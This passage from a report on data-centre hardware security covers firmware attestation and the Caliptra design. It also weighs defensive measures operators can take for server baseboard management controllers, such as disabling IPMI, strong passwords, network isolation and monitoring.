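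Customers also have to trust the code that takes the measurements. On the H100, part of that code is in read-only memory that no customer receives as a file. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed an alternative for future chips called Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that measures and verifies firmware. Anyone can read its circuit description and code, but a buyer would still have to trust that the manufacturer built the chip from that design.

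Attestation is most useful when combined with code analysis. Suppose a laboratory spends a month examining one version of its BMC firmware and finds no serious flaws. Attestation can then show which of its 10,000 servers run exactly that version, so the laboratory doesn't have to repeat the work on each. SAFE's reports include a hash of the reviewed firmware for the same reason. The comparison only works if the laboratory can calculate the expected measurement from the file it analysed. If the vendor supplies the reference values without explaining how it derived them, the laboratory has to trust the vendor that they match that file.

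### Measures an operator controls

Operators don't need a vendor's source code, or its cooperation, to restrict access to their controllers. Moore ranks several measures for BMCs. None of them blocks every route:

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off IPMI | Flaws in IPMI's network login, and password guessing based on the early proof | Flaws in Redfish and the web interface |
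| Disable the host's internal IPMI channel | Somebody who controls the host adding BMC accounts through it | The hardware bridges in ASPEED chips, and attacks over the network |
| Use a different username and a long password on every BMC | Guessed and reused passwords | Login bypasses |
| Put BMCs on a separate network, through their own ports | Attacks from the internet and from ordinary office computers | Attacks from an administrator's computer or from the host |
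| Give each BMC its own network segment | An attacker moving from one BMC to the next | Attacks from the system that manages all of them |

Switching off IPMI removes a lot of old code, but Redfish is more common on the internet. In Moore's scan, 84,765 hosts responded to Redfish requests and 40,634 to IPMI. Moore therefore recommends accepting Redfish connections only from approved addresses. That would have kept most attackers away from AMI's login bypass, as long as the network enforced the rule rather than the faulty login code doing so.

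The internal IPMI channel lets software on the host read sensors and change BMC settings, usually without a BMC password. Cloud providers that rent out whole servers disable it, since the customer has full control of the host. The best place to disable it is in the BMC's own settings. Moore also suggests blocking the relevant drivers in the host's operating system, but an attacker with administrator rights on the host could undo that. Some monitoring tools use the channel, so operators should test the change first.

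Passwords deserve more attention than they usually get, because IPMI lets an attacker test guesses offline. Some HPE controllers left the factory with a password of eight digits. There are 100 million of these, and Moore estimates that one GPU can try them all in seconds. A random password of 16 letters and digits is a different matter:

```
possible passwords                   62^16 ≈ 4.8 × 10^28
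time at 100 million guesses a second       ≈ 1.5 × 10^13 years
```

An unusual username also helps, because some controllers send the early proof only for accounts that exist. Neither precaution helps if an attacker can bypass the login code, as was possible in OpenBMC.

A separate management network is the most widely recommended measure. In June 2023, CISA ordered US federal agencies to take exposed management interfaces off the internet, or put proper access controls in front of them, within 14 days of discovery. For servers that can't yet be patched, runZero recommends allowing access only from trusted addresses or through a secure VPN, and watching the remaining connections more closely.

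Moore points out that even when a BMC and its server use separate network cables, a network link inside the chassis can still connect them without passing through a switch. An attacker who takes over the host can use this link to reach the BMC, and network rules elsewhere in the data centre don't affect that traffic. The operator has to disable the link on the server itself or restrict what the BMC accepts through it.

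Attacks can also go from the BMC to the host, and the IOMMU does not always stop them. A BMC can often change the host's boot settings, and Moore describes how somebody who controls a Supermicro BMC could use this to start the host with the IOMMU off. An operator who relies on the IOMMU should therefore check after every restart that it is active, using a record that the BMC can't alter.

Unlike patching and code review, isolation also works against flaws nobody has found yet. It is harder to maintain than it looks, since one wrongly connected cable or forgotten firewall rule can undo it. The weakest point is usually the system administrators use to manage the BMCs, because it needs access to every one of them. An attacker who takes it over can reach the whole fleet however well the operator has separated the controllers from each other, so this system needs the strictest login rules and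 should do nothing else. BMC traffic is fairly predictable, which makes monitoring easier. If a controller that normally answers one management server suddenly opens a connection to another machine, operators should investigate immediately.
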